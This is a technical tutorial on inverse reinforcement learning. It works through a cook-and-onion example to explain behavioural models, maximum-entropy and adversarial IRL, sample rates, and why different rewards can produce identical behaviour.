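# Inferring Reward Functions from Human Choices: Identifiability, Confounds and Validation

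## From behaviour to goals: the problem and its terms

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone was trying to achieve from a record of what they did. The term also refers to the methods for tackling this problem. The inferred goal is expressed as a reward function, which assigns each situation and action a number representing how good it is for whoever is acting. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) lists helicopter flying, boat sailing, driving styles and taxi routes among the behaviours researchers have studied with IRL.

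Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) inverts ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Ordinary reinforcement learning requires someone to specify the reward first, which is often harder than it looks. Arora and Doshi give the example of a self-driving car joining a busy motorway. A designer might give the car +1 whenever it brings its speed closer to that of the car it must merge behind, and −1 whenever it does the opposite. This reward leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, each of which needs its own term and tuning. People who merge well already balance these factors, so a recording of their driving should contain the information the designer lacks, which IRL attempts to extract.

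### The cook and the onion

In an invented example, a cook and a partner work side by side, each making their own soup. Every so often the cook picks up an onion and either keeps it or gives it to the partner. Keeping and giving are the two *actions*. The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for the choice and for what follows, which here is only whether the partner already has an onion. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that an action leads from one state to the next. Here they are all 0 or 1. When the cook picks up the next onion, the partner has one if the cook gave away the last, and has none if the cook kept it, because the partner has used up any they had.

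Now suppose the cook's reward function is as follows.

| Partner's onion now | Cook's action | Reward | Partner's onion next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keep | 2 | None |
| None | Give | 3 | Has one |
| Has one | Keep | 2 | None |
| Has one | Give | 0 | Has one |

The gift does nothing for the cook's own soup, so the 3 in this example represents how much the cook cares that the partner has something to cook with.

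Rewards also arrive at different times, and the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 written $\gamma$, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an onion kept now counts for 2, the next one for 1.8 and the one after that for 1.62. The sum of these shrunken rewards over a whole run is the *return*. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and since chance can enter through the policy or the dynamics, what matters in judging a policy is its average or *expected return*. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as follows, here with the first steps written out:

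$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_0, a_0, s_1) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2, s_3) + \cdots\big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the runs that the policy produces. The reward can depend on the state that comes next, $s_{t+1}$, as well as on the action, which will matter once onions start landing on the floor. States, actions, dynamics, reward, discount factor and a starting point together make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in this field. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle the odds of what happens next, however the cook got there.

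The forward problem is to find the best behaviour for a given reward. If the partner starts with no onion, a cook who always keeps earns 2 at every step, for a return of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. A cook who always gives earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. A cook who gives when the partner has none and keeps otherwise alternates between earning 3 and 2, for a return of about 25.3, and no policy does better. If the reward for giving to a partner who has none is lowered from 3 to 1, this sharing policy returns only about 14.7, and the best policy is to keep every onion.

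In the inverse problem, an observer watches the cook and records each state and action but cannot see the rewards. The cook is called the *demonstrator*, and the recorded runs are called *demonstrations*. In Arora and Doshi's formal version, the observer has a Markov decision process with the reward missing and a set of demonstrations, and must find the reward function that best explains them.

To infer the demonstrator's reward, the observer needs a *behavioural model*, an assumed rule that turns the reward into choices. In the simplest model, the cook always chooses the best available action. On that assumption, if the notebook repeatedly records onions going to an empty-handed partner, the number in the second row of the table can't be 1. But the observer can't tell that it is 3, because any number above 2 would lead to the same notebook entries.

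### Why infer a reward at all?

A machine that is only meant to do what the cook does does not obviously need the cook's reward. It could learn the policy directly from the notebook (give if the partner has none, keep if the partner has one). This method, *behaviour cloning*, treats the demonstrations as examples of the right action in each state and fits a policy to them without using a reward function.

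Learning from stated comparisons also produces a reward function, but it uses different evidence from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A person looks at two possible courses of events and says which is better, and the reward function is then fitted to many such answers. These questions can cover situations that never arise in practice. IRL relies on what people do anyway, so nobody has to interrupt them. Both methods need an assumption about how people's values affect the evidence, whether that evidence is their answers or their actions.

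The usual argument for inferring a reward instead of cloning a policy is that the reward will still be useful when the surroundings change. Suppose the partner moves to the far side of the room, so that the cook has to throw the onion, and half of the throws end on the floor. The cloned policy still gives the onion away whenever the partner has none. A machine with the reward function can recalculate. A throw now earns 3 only half of the time, or 1.5 on average, while keeping the onion earns 2, so the machine should keep it. Arora and Doshi make the general point that a small change in the dynamics can make a copied policy useless, with no straightforward way to repair it, while the reward stays the same and at worst needs extending to new states.

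Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea that a reward is the most succinct and transferable description of a task back to the early IRL literature, but say only that people believe it. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) call it a "presupposition". The cook example shows why this caution is warranted. If the true number were 5 instead of 3, a throw would be worth 2.5 on average and the cook should keep throwing, yet in the old kitchen a cook with a 3 and a cook with a 5 fill the notebook identically. The argument for transfer is therefore sound for the *true* reward, but whether it holds for an *inferred* one depends on how accurate the inference is in the respects that matter in the new kitchen.

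### Where the problem came from

Control engineers were the first to study how to infer goals from behaviour. They usually chose a criterion, such as keeping an aircraft's tracking error small, and computed the controls that best met it. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started instead with an optimal policy and the constraints of the problem, and looked for the criterion or criteria that lead to that policy. They found methods of solution in some simple cases. A year later, Rudolf Kalman thoroughly analysed what became known as the inverse optimal control problem, for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic criteria.

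Kalman studied control laws in general, but others applied the inverse problem to people almost at once. In their NASA report *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) assumed that a human operator at the controls is optimising something and tried to compute what it was, using other researchers' published mathematical models of operators. They called their data inconclusive, though some trends fitted the idea that operators optimise. Their more lasting contribution was a warning that any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under some criterion, so the analyst has to restrict the criteria in advance.

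Economists came to the problem separately, calling their approach structural estimation, and their best-known example resembles the cook's problem. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to replace each bus's engine. The state was the mileage since the last replacement. Rust had up to ten years of monthly records and fitted the model to 104 buses. The records did not show what Zurcher thought it cost to run an old engine, including the goodwill lost when a bus broke down with passengers aboard. Operations researchers had long started from costs and derived the best replacement schedule, but Rust wrote, "I go backwards and infer the objective function".

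Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses about 57,600 miles sooner on average than in the older ones, even though they cost about 25 per cent more to replace. According to the fitted model, he behaved as if monthly maintenance costs rose by 3.75 dollars for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses, compared with 1.70 dollars on the older ones, which would make earlier replacement sensible.

Rust also wanted to predict how many engines Zurcher would buy if the price doubled. Prices had hardly changed, so a curve drawn through past prices and purchases could have almost any slope. Rust compared a model of Zurcher as a planner who looks ahead with a model of someone who weighs only the current month's costs. The two models predict the same number of replacements at the price Zurcher actually paid but different numbers at other prices, so the earlier argument for transfer applies to his decisions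 too. The models could be distinguished using the monthly mileage records, which the planner model fit clearly better. A later replication, *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, resolved discrepancies in how the data had been processed. The estimates shifted modestly, and the statistical tests came out essentially the same.

Russell (1998) introduced the problem to machine learning in an extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. Arora and Doshi report that he already had modelling human and animal behaviour in mind as a use for it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and offered three algorithms for choosing among them. Their two motivations were to acquire a skill from an expert and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

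### Imitating, predicting and valuing

Researchers still have these two motives, and success means something different for each. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) distinguished between learning a policy from an expert and cases in which knowing the reward "is a goal by itself". Prediction is a third aim, and much confusion comes from judging work done for one aim by the standard of another.

Someone who wants to *imitate* an expert needs a machine that does the task well. Arora and Doshi describe a system that inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used them to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. The 24 inferred weights needn't match the pilot's true preferences as long as the helicopter flies properly, a point Skalse and Abate make about imitation in general. Counting how often the machine and the expert choose the same action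 is still a poor test because, as Arora and Doshi point out, two policies may differ in only one state, and the whole task may depend on that state. They suggest measuring instead how much value, by the true reward, the learned policy loses.

*Predicting* what someone will do next, such as which route a taxi driver will take, requires accurate probabilities for choices that were not used to fit the model. A model with the wrong reward can meet this requirement while conditions stay roughly the same. For example, Rust's model of Zurcher as short-sighted predicts the correct number of engine replacements at the old price.

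Learning what someone *values* is the most demanding of the three, because the reward itself is what we want to learn. It is also what people have in mind when they propose IRL as a way of making machines serve human ends. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose reward is defined as the reward of the human it works with, but which doesn't initially know what that reward is. Such a robot can imitate and predict the human perfectly and still infer the wrong reward. Suppose our cook hands over onions only because the head chef insists on it. A machine that copies the cook will share onions correctly, and an observer who predicts more sharing will be right whenever the head chef is there. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the cook cares about the partner, and a machine that did so might wrongly make sacrifices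 for the partner on the cook's behalf.

For this third aim, most of the work remains after the behaviour has been recorded. The first question is how much of the reward even unlimited records would determine. Rust could change Zurcher's discount factor from 0.98 to 0.999999 with almost no effect on how well the model fitted. The second is what, besides concern for the partner, could explain handing the partner those onions. The third is what somebody needs to check before a machine acts on the inferred reward in another kitchen.

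## How an algorithm recovers a reward from recorded choices

In a simpler version of the cook's kitchen, the partner uses up every gift before the next onion arrives. The partner is therefore empty-handed at every choice, and nothing the cook does now changes what happens later. An observer records 100 choices. The cook gives the onion away 20 times and keeps it 80 times.

An observer who assumes the cook always takes the best action can't learn much from this record. If either giving or keeping were worth even slightly more than the other, the cook would have chosen it every time. The only rewards that fit a mixed record make the two exactly equal, and those would fit a 50–50 split just as well. To use the fact that keeping was four times as common, the observer needs a behavioural model in which people usually, but not always, take the better action.

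### Three behavioural models

Most IRL algorithms, according to Skalse and Abate, assume one of three behavioural models. Each of them judges an action by what it leads to as well as by its immediate reward. The *optimal Q-function*, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible ever after:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big],$$

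where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ ranges over the actions available there.

Under *optimal choice*, the demonstrator takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$ in the current state, and may split ties in any way.

Under *Boltzmann choice*, better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta Q^*(s,a')\big)}.$$

The positive number $\beta$ is the *rationality parameter*. When it is close to 0, the demonstrator picks almost at random, and as it grows, Boltzmann choice approaches optimal choice.

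Under *maximum causal entropy*, the demonstrator maximises the return plus a bonus for being unpredictable:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\Big].$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the action probabilities, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$. It is 0 for someone who always does the same thing in a given state and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for someone who tosses a coin between two actions. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the bonus counts. "Causal" means that the entropy of each action depends only on what the demonstrator knows when acting, and not on how later chance events turn out. The policy that maximises this sum has the Boltzmann form with $\beta = 1/\alpha$, but with a "soft" Q-function in place of $Q^*$:

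$$Q^{S}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^{S}(s',a')/\alpha\big)\Big].$$

The only change is that a smoothed maximum replaces the sharp one. A Boltzmann cook makes slips but values each action as if it will make none in future, whereas the soft values account for future randomness. The two models differ in the original kitchen, where a gift leaves the partner with an onion next time. With the original rewards, a discount factor of 0.9 and a rationality parameter of 1, the models predict the following.

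| Behavioural model | Gives when partner has none | Gives when partner has one |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | 100% | 0% |
| Boltzmann choice | 63% | 8% |
| Maximum causal entropy | 57% | 6% |

Giving an onion to a partner who already has one is a serious mistake, and the cook could make it after each gift. The maximum causal entropy cook therefore gives a little less often. Skalse and Abate argue that the model is realistic with a similar example, in which a traveller with limited planning ability may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections to miss.

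The two noisy models also differ when several routes are equally good. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three equally rewarding paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The Boltzmann model splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the separate path gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. Their maximum-entropy model gives each path a third. The Boltzmann probabilities change on the way back from B to A, where the forks come in a different order, even though the paths are the same.

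### What 20 gifts in 100 reveal

In the simpler kitchen, the future is the same whether the cook gives or keeps, so it cancels out of the comparison. Boltzmann choice and maximum causal entropy then agree:

$$\log \frac{\pi(\text{give})}{\pi(\text{keep})} = \beta\,\big[R(\text{give}) - R(\text{keep})\big].$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of giving, which the observer estimates as $\log(20/80) \approx -1.39$. If the rationality parameter is 1, the reward for giving is 1.39 lower than the reward for keeping. If it is 2, the reward for giving is 0.69 lower.

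The record determines only this difference. Rewards of 0 for keeping and −1.39 for giving fit exactly as well as rewards of 2 and 0.61. The size of the difference also depends on how reliably the observer assumes the cook chooses, because a cook who slightly prefers keeping and chooses reliably leaves the same record as one who strongly prefers keeping and chooses erratically. If either noisy model is right, the observer can still conclude that the cook would rather keep the onion.

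Researchers often deal with the missing scale by choosing a unit. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) sets the demonstrator's temperature, $1/\beta$, to 1 by measuring rewards in units of that temperature. It also fixes the average reward in each state, which settles the missing zero point. These choices cause no problems when the rewards describe a single demonstrator. But if two cooks each share 20 of every 100 onions, and one chooses twice as reliably as the other, both get a reward of −1.39 for sharing an onion relative to keeping it, even though the more reliable cook dislikes sharing half as much as the other does.

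### Rewards as weighted sums

A real problem may have thousands of states, and no record is long enough to fit a separate number to each. The usual remedy is to describe situations and actions by a few measured properties, or *features*, and to write the reward as a weighted sum of them:

$$R_\theta(s,a) = \theta_1 \phi_1(s,a) + \theta_2 \phi_2(s,a) + \cdots = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a).$$

The $\phi$s are the features, and the observer has to find the weights $\theta$. The original kitchen needs three features: keeping an onion (weight 2), giving one to an empty-handed partner (weight 3) and giving one to a partner who already has one (weight 0).

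With a reward of this form, the return depends on behaviour only through the *feature counts*, which are the totals of each feature over a run, with the same discounting, if any, as the return. The cook who alternates between giving and keeping has discounted counts of about 5.26 for useful gifts and 4.74 for onions kept, so the return is $3 \times 5.26 + 2 \times 4.74$, or about 25.3, as found earlier. A machine with the same average feature counts as the demonstrator therefore earns the same average return, whatever the true weights are.

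Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm that learns a task by assuming this kind of linear reward. They showed that it performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Matching counts is therefore enough for imitation, but it doesn't determine the weights, because many policies can have the same counts and setting every weight to zero makes any behaviour optimal.

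### Deriving the maximum-entropy update

Ziebart and colleagues settled which policy to choose by taking, among all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrators' feature counts, the one with the highest entropy. Any other choice would build in preferences between paths that the counts do not support. When the dynamics involve no chance, this distribution is

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta} \exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta),$$

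where $\zeta$ is a path, $f_\zeta$ is its feature counts, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely, which amounts to a rationality parameter of 1.

The observer now looks for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. If $\tilde f$ is the demonstrators' average feature counts, the average log-probability of a recorded path is

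$$L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(\theta).$$

To improve the weights, the observer needs the slope of $L$ in each direction. The slope of the first term is simply $\tilde f$. For the second term, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla \log Z(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)} \sum_\zeta f_\zeta \exp(\theta \cdot f_\zeta) = \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta,$$

which is the average feature counts of someone who follows the policy for the current weights. Putting the two together,

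$$\nabla L(\theta) = \underbrace{\tilde f}_{\text{demonstrators' counts}} - \underbrace{\sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta}_{\text{current policy's counts}}.$$

The algorithm raises the weight of anything the demonstrators did more often than the current policy does and lowers the weight of anything they did less often. It repeats this until the counts match.

In the simpler kitchen, the only feature is "gave the onion away", with keeping fixed at 0. The demonstrator's average count per choice is 0.20. The algorithm starts with a weight of 0 and changes it by four times the gap at each step.

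| Step | Weight on giving | Policy's rate of giving | Recorded rate minus policy's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.500 | −0.300 |
| 1 | −1.200 | 0.231 | −0.031 |
| 2 | −1.326 | 0.210 | −0.010 |
| 3 | −1.365 | 0.203 | −0.003 |

The weight is heading for −1.39, the answer that the log-odds gave directly.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same update by starting from the policy. Among the policies that match the feature counts in the recorded choices, they look for the one with the highest causal entropy. The standard solution assigns a Lagrange multiplier to each feature count, and these multipliers are the reward weights. Their derivation also covers stochastic dynamics, where the soft Q-function determines the policy.

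The simple path formula fails when outcomes depend on chance. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a traveller who can take a long, safe road to a reward of 1, or a shortcut that leads to the same reward half of the time and to −100 otherwise. If an observer multiplies the path formula by the probability of each outcome, the formula treats the lucky outcome as something the traveller can choose, with a penalty of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. When delay matters enough, the formula predicts that the traveller will take the shortcut, although the safe road is always better on average. It would likewise treat a cook who throws onions as able to choose whether the throws land.

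Maximum entropy remains a standard starting point. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) teaches it, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses the causal version to choose among policies that match an expert's long-run feature statistics.

### Why fitting means solving the forward problem again and again

The demonstrators' counts are fixed by the record, but the policy's counts depend on the weights, so the algorithm must recompute them after every update. In the simpler kitchen, this takes one line of arithmetic. In the original kitchen, the number of gifts to an empty-handed partner depends on how often the partner is empty-handed, which depends on the cook's earlier choices. Changing any one weight can alter all of the counts, and the algorithm can find the new ones only by solving the forward problem for the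 new reward.

A run of 100 choices between two actions has about $10^{30}$ possible paths, which is too many to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the feature counts in two sweeps. The backward sweep starts at the end of the run and computes, for each state, the combined weight of all the paths that lead on from it. The ratios between these totals give the probability of each action. The forward sweep starts from the first state and uses these probabilities to compute how often the policy visits each state, which determines the feature counts.

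They needed this efficiency because their map of the roads around Pittsburgh had more than 300,000 road segments as states. The demonstrations came from 25 taxi drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The features were 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. After fitting the weights to a fifth of the usable trips, Ziebart and colleagues predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. The model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77 per cent for Boltzmann choice and 72 per cent for a model in which drivers take the fastest road. These results show that the method predicts routes well, but they are weaker evidence about what the drivers valued, because even the model based only on time came within seven percentage points.

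### Bayesian IRL: a distribution over rewards

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes maximum-entropy IRL as a search for a distribution over reward functions. This is loose, since the distribution that Ziebart and colleagues derive is over paths, and the method ends with a single set of weights. Bayesian IRL, the approach of Ramachandran and Amir (2007), does produce a distribution over rewards. The observer starts with a *prior*, which says how plausible each reward is before seeing any choices, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

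$$P(R \mid \text{record}) \propto P(R) \prod_{(s,a)\,\text{in record}} \pi_R(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_R$ is the Boltzmann policy for the candidate reward $R$.

Suppose the observer of the simpler kitchen starts by treating all values of the reward difference as equally likely and assumes that the rationality parameter is 1. After 20 gifts in 100 choices, there is a 95 per cent probability that the difference lies between about −1.9 and −0.9. With 200 gifts in 1,000 choices, the range narrows to about −1.5 to −1.2. The width of the range shows how much uncertainty remains because the record is limited, which a single best estimate doesn't show.

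The observer can also treat the rationality parameter as unknown and give it a prior. But the probability of the record depends only on the product of the rationality parameter and the reward difference. With more choices, the estimate of this product converges to −1.39, and only the prior determines how to divide it between the two. A narrow range for the reward difference may therefore come from a narrow prior on how reliably the cook chooses.

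Bayesian IRL also takes a lot of computation. Inferring a distribution over rewards involves evaluating a great many candidates, and finding $Q^*$ for each one means solving the forward problem again. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated the method only in relatively simple environments.

### Deep IRL: a neural network in place of the sum

A weighted sum can't represent every preference. Suppose the cook cares about giving an onion only if the partner both is empty-handed and has a pot on the boil. Separate weights for "empty-handed" and "pot on the boil" can't express this, because neither condition should add anything on its own. The observer would have to think of the combination in advance and add it as a feature.

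*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the sum with a neural network that maps a state's features to its reward. The maximum-entropy update stays almost the same. For each state, the algorithm subtracts the current policy's expected number of visits from the demonstrators' number. The state's reward should rise if the difference is positive and fall if it is negative. Backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, converts these differences into changes to the network's weights. The algorithm must still solve the forward problem at every step.

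One test of the method used grids of randomly coloured red and blue squares. The reward was positive if exactly four squares in a three-by-three block were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise, so the colour of any single square was a poor guide to the reward. The network reconstructed this reward accurately, but the weighted sum did not. A rival method based on Gaussian processes, which assume that similar features have similar rewards, needed many more demonstrations than the network. On an easier benchmark with smoother rewards, the network needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian-process method.

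In these tests the demonstrators were simulated, so Wulfmeier and colleagues could compare the result with a reward they had written themselves. No such reward is available for human demonstrators, such as the players in a later study of altruism that used deep IRL. A network also has no weight labelled "concern for the partner", so the observer has to reconstruct this quantity by changing the network's inputs and seeing how the reward changes. Gleave and Toyer add that the method's original justification, which was based on matching feature counts, doesn't hold for a nonlinear reward, although the method seems to work well in practice.

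### Adversarial IRL: learning the reward and the policy together

The methods so far solve the forward problem completely at every step, usually with known dynamics. Adversarial IRL does neither. In Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm trains a policy by trial and error alongside a classifier, the *discriminator*, which estimates whether a choice came from the demonstrator or from the policy. The discriminator has a special form:

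$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $f$ is a learned function that plays the part of the reward. The algorithm alternates between improving the discriminator and training the policy on the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$. Substituting the formula for $D$ turns this into $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The second term, averaged over the policy's actions, is their entropy, so the policy is pursuing the maximum causal entropy objective with $f$ as the reward.

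In the simpler kitchen, suppose the policy starts by giving half of the time. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of choices from the cook and the policy, its best estimate of the probability that a gift came from the cook is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29 per cent. This corresponds to $f(\text{give}) = \log 0.2 \approx -1.61$, and the same calculation for keeping yields $f(\text{keep}) = \log 0.8 \approx -0.22$. The difference is again −1.39. The policy's training reward is now −0.92 for giving and +0.47 for keeping, so it learns to give less often. Once it gives 20 per cent of the time, the discriminator's best estimate is 50 per cent for either action, and training has converged.

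In a kitchen where gifts have consequences, $f$ also absorbs the value of what follows each action, which depends on the dynamics of that kitchen. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into a reward and a correction for future value:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

They proved that restricting $g$ to depend only on the state recovers the true reward up to a constant, provided that the true reward also depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and the states meet a further condition on how they connect. In small random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, the restricted version recovered the true reward, while a version whose $g$ could depend on the action did not. The restriction would not suit the cook, whose reward depends on what they do with the onion as well as on whether the partner has one.

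Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can hurt imitation. On a simulated running task, adversarial IRL scored about 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only reward, while the expert scored 1,811. A good imitation score also doesn't prove that the learned reward is good. Gleave and Toyer point out that in a simulated hopping task, a fixed positive reward for every step until the robot falls over is enough to produce competent-looking hopping. Some network designs can only produce positive rewards before the end of a run, so an algorithm that uses them may appear to solve such a task regardless of what it has learned from the demonstrations.

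### How many demonstrations it takes

Demonstrations take time and money to collect, and theory now describes fairly precisely how error falls as more are added. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies entropy-based IRL with rewards that are weighted sums of features. Earlier guarantees had errors that shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of recorded runs. The paper proves a rate of $1/n$ for both the squared error in the weights and a standard measure of the gap between the expert's behaviour and the fitted policy's. When the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can improve on this rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

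They also found that matching feature counts and maximising the probability of the recorded actions give the same answer when data are unlimited, but with finite data they do so only if the dynamics involve no chance. Otherwise, chance events in the record, such as an unusual run of thrown onions that landed, can make the answers differ. Matching feature counts is still a convex problem when the reward is a weighted sum of features, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Maximising the probability of the actions can lose this property.

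The faster rate applies when an error in the weights is counted in proportion to how much it changes behaviour. An error in a combination of weights that doesn't affect what the demonstrator does counts as zero, however large it is. The analysis also fixes the weight on entropy in advance, just as the observer of the cook has to fix the rationality parameter. Going from 100 choices to 1,000 cuts the typical error in the cook's reward difference from about 0.25 to 0.08 if the rationality parameter is 1, but it doesn't narrow the gap between −1.39 and −0.69.

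## Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

Even an observer who knew the cook's policy exactly would be unable to choose between −1.39 and −0.69.

### What it means for a reward to be identifiable

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function $f$ that takes in a reward and returns a policy, with the dynamics and the discount factor held fixed. If the true reward is $R^*$, unlimited data reveal the policy $f(R^*)$. An algorithm that assumes the right model then ends up with some reward $\hat R$ that satisfies

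$$f(\hat R) = f(R^*).$$

The reward is *identifiable* if $R^*$ is the only reward that satisfies this equation, and only *partially identifiable* if others do too. Nothing in the record then favours one candidate over another. Skalse and Abate describe the set of candidates by the changes that turn one into another. In the simpler kitchen, for example, if choices are Boltzmann with a known rationality parameter, the candidates differ only by an added constant.

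Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, distinguish non-identifiability from having too little data. If the demonstrator keeps returning to a state, the share of visits on which they take a given action converges to the true probability. The same kind of counting reveals the dynamics. Identifiability concerns what remains unknown about the reward after this ordinary statistical estimation is complete.

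In a large problem, it may be hard to tell whether a wide range of answers comes from too few runs or from different rewards that produce the same behaviour. The curvature of the fit, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use to weight errors, can show which. It measures how sharply the fit worsens as a combination of reward weights moves away from its best value. More runs will eventually pin down a combination if the curvature is small, but not if it is exactly zero.

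A demonstrator who always takes the best action may never enter certain states, and collecting more data won't show what they would do there. The noisy models avoid this problem because they give every action some probability, so the demonstrator eventually reaches every state that the dynamics allow.

### Constant rewards, units and zero points

Under optimal choice, a constant reward fits every possible record because it makes every policy equally good. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that further experiments can't resolve this ambiguity. An indifferent person may behave exactly like someone with strong preferences, so an algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifferent people would misjudge some people who do have preferences. They therefore allow an algorithm to return any reward when the true reward is constant. Under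 the noisy models, choices can provide evidence against indifference. An indifferent cook would give away about half of the onions, so 20 gifts in 100 choices all but rules out indifference.

Optimal choices also don't determine the reward's unit or zero point. Amin and Singh's example has four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which lead to the same best policies in every environment. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity *representational*, since it concerns how to write the reward down, like the choice between dollars and cents. Their other category, *experimental* ambiguity, covers rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some environments but not in the one observed.

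Under Boltzmann choice, the unit is no longer open once the observer has assumed a value for the rationality parameter.

### Potential shaping: a corridor with two rewards

A less obvious ambiguity comes from moving credit between steps. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and call it the state's *potential*. *Potential shaping* changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

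Each move now earns the discounted potential of the state it enters and costs the potential of the state it leaves. Over a run, these additions cancel almost completely:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The other potentials cancel, leaving only that of the starting state, which the demonstrator doesn't control. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

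Suppose a person walks along a corridor with three states: start, middle and goal. At each step they either advance or stay, and once they reach the goal they remain there. They earn 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. Now suppose we apply a potential of 10 to the middle state and 0 to the other two.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
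| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Start to middle | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Middle to goal | 1 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 |
| Stay at the goal | 0 | 0 |

Walking straight from start to goal returns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 under the shaped one, even though the shaped rewards, read one at a time, suggest that this person loves the middle and dislikes the goal. Someone who really loved the middle would settle there, but the shaped reward gives no reason to. Walking to the middle and staying for good earns 9 once and then loses 1 at every step, for a return of exactly 0, the same as under the original reward. Noisy choices don't distinguish the two rewards either. A Boltzmann walker with a rationality parameter of 10 advances 71 per cent of the time at the start and 73 per cent in the middle under either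 reward.

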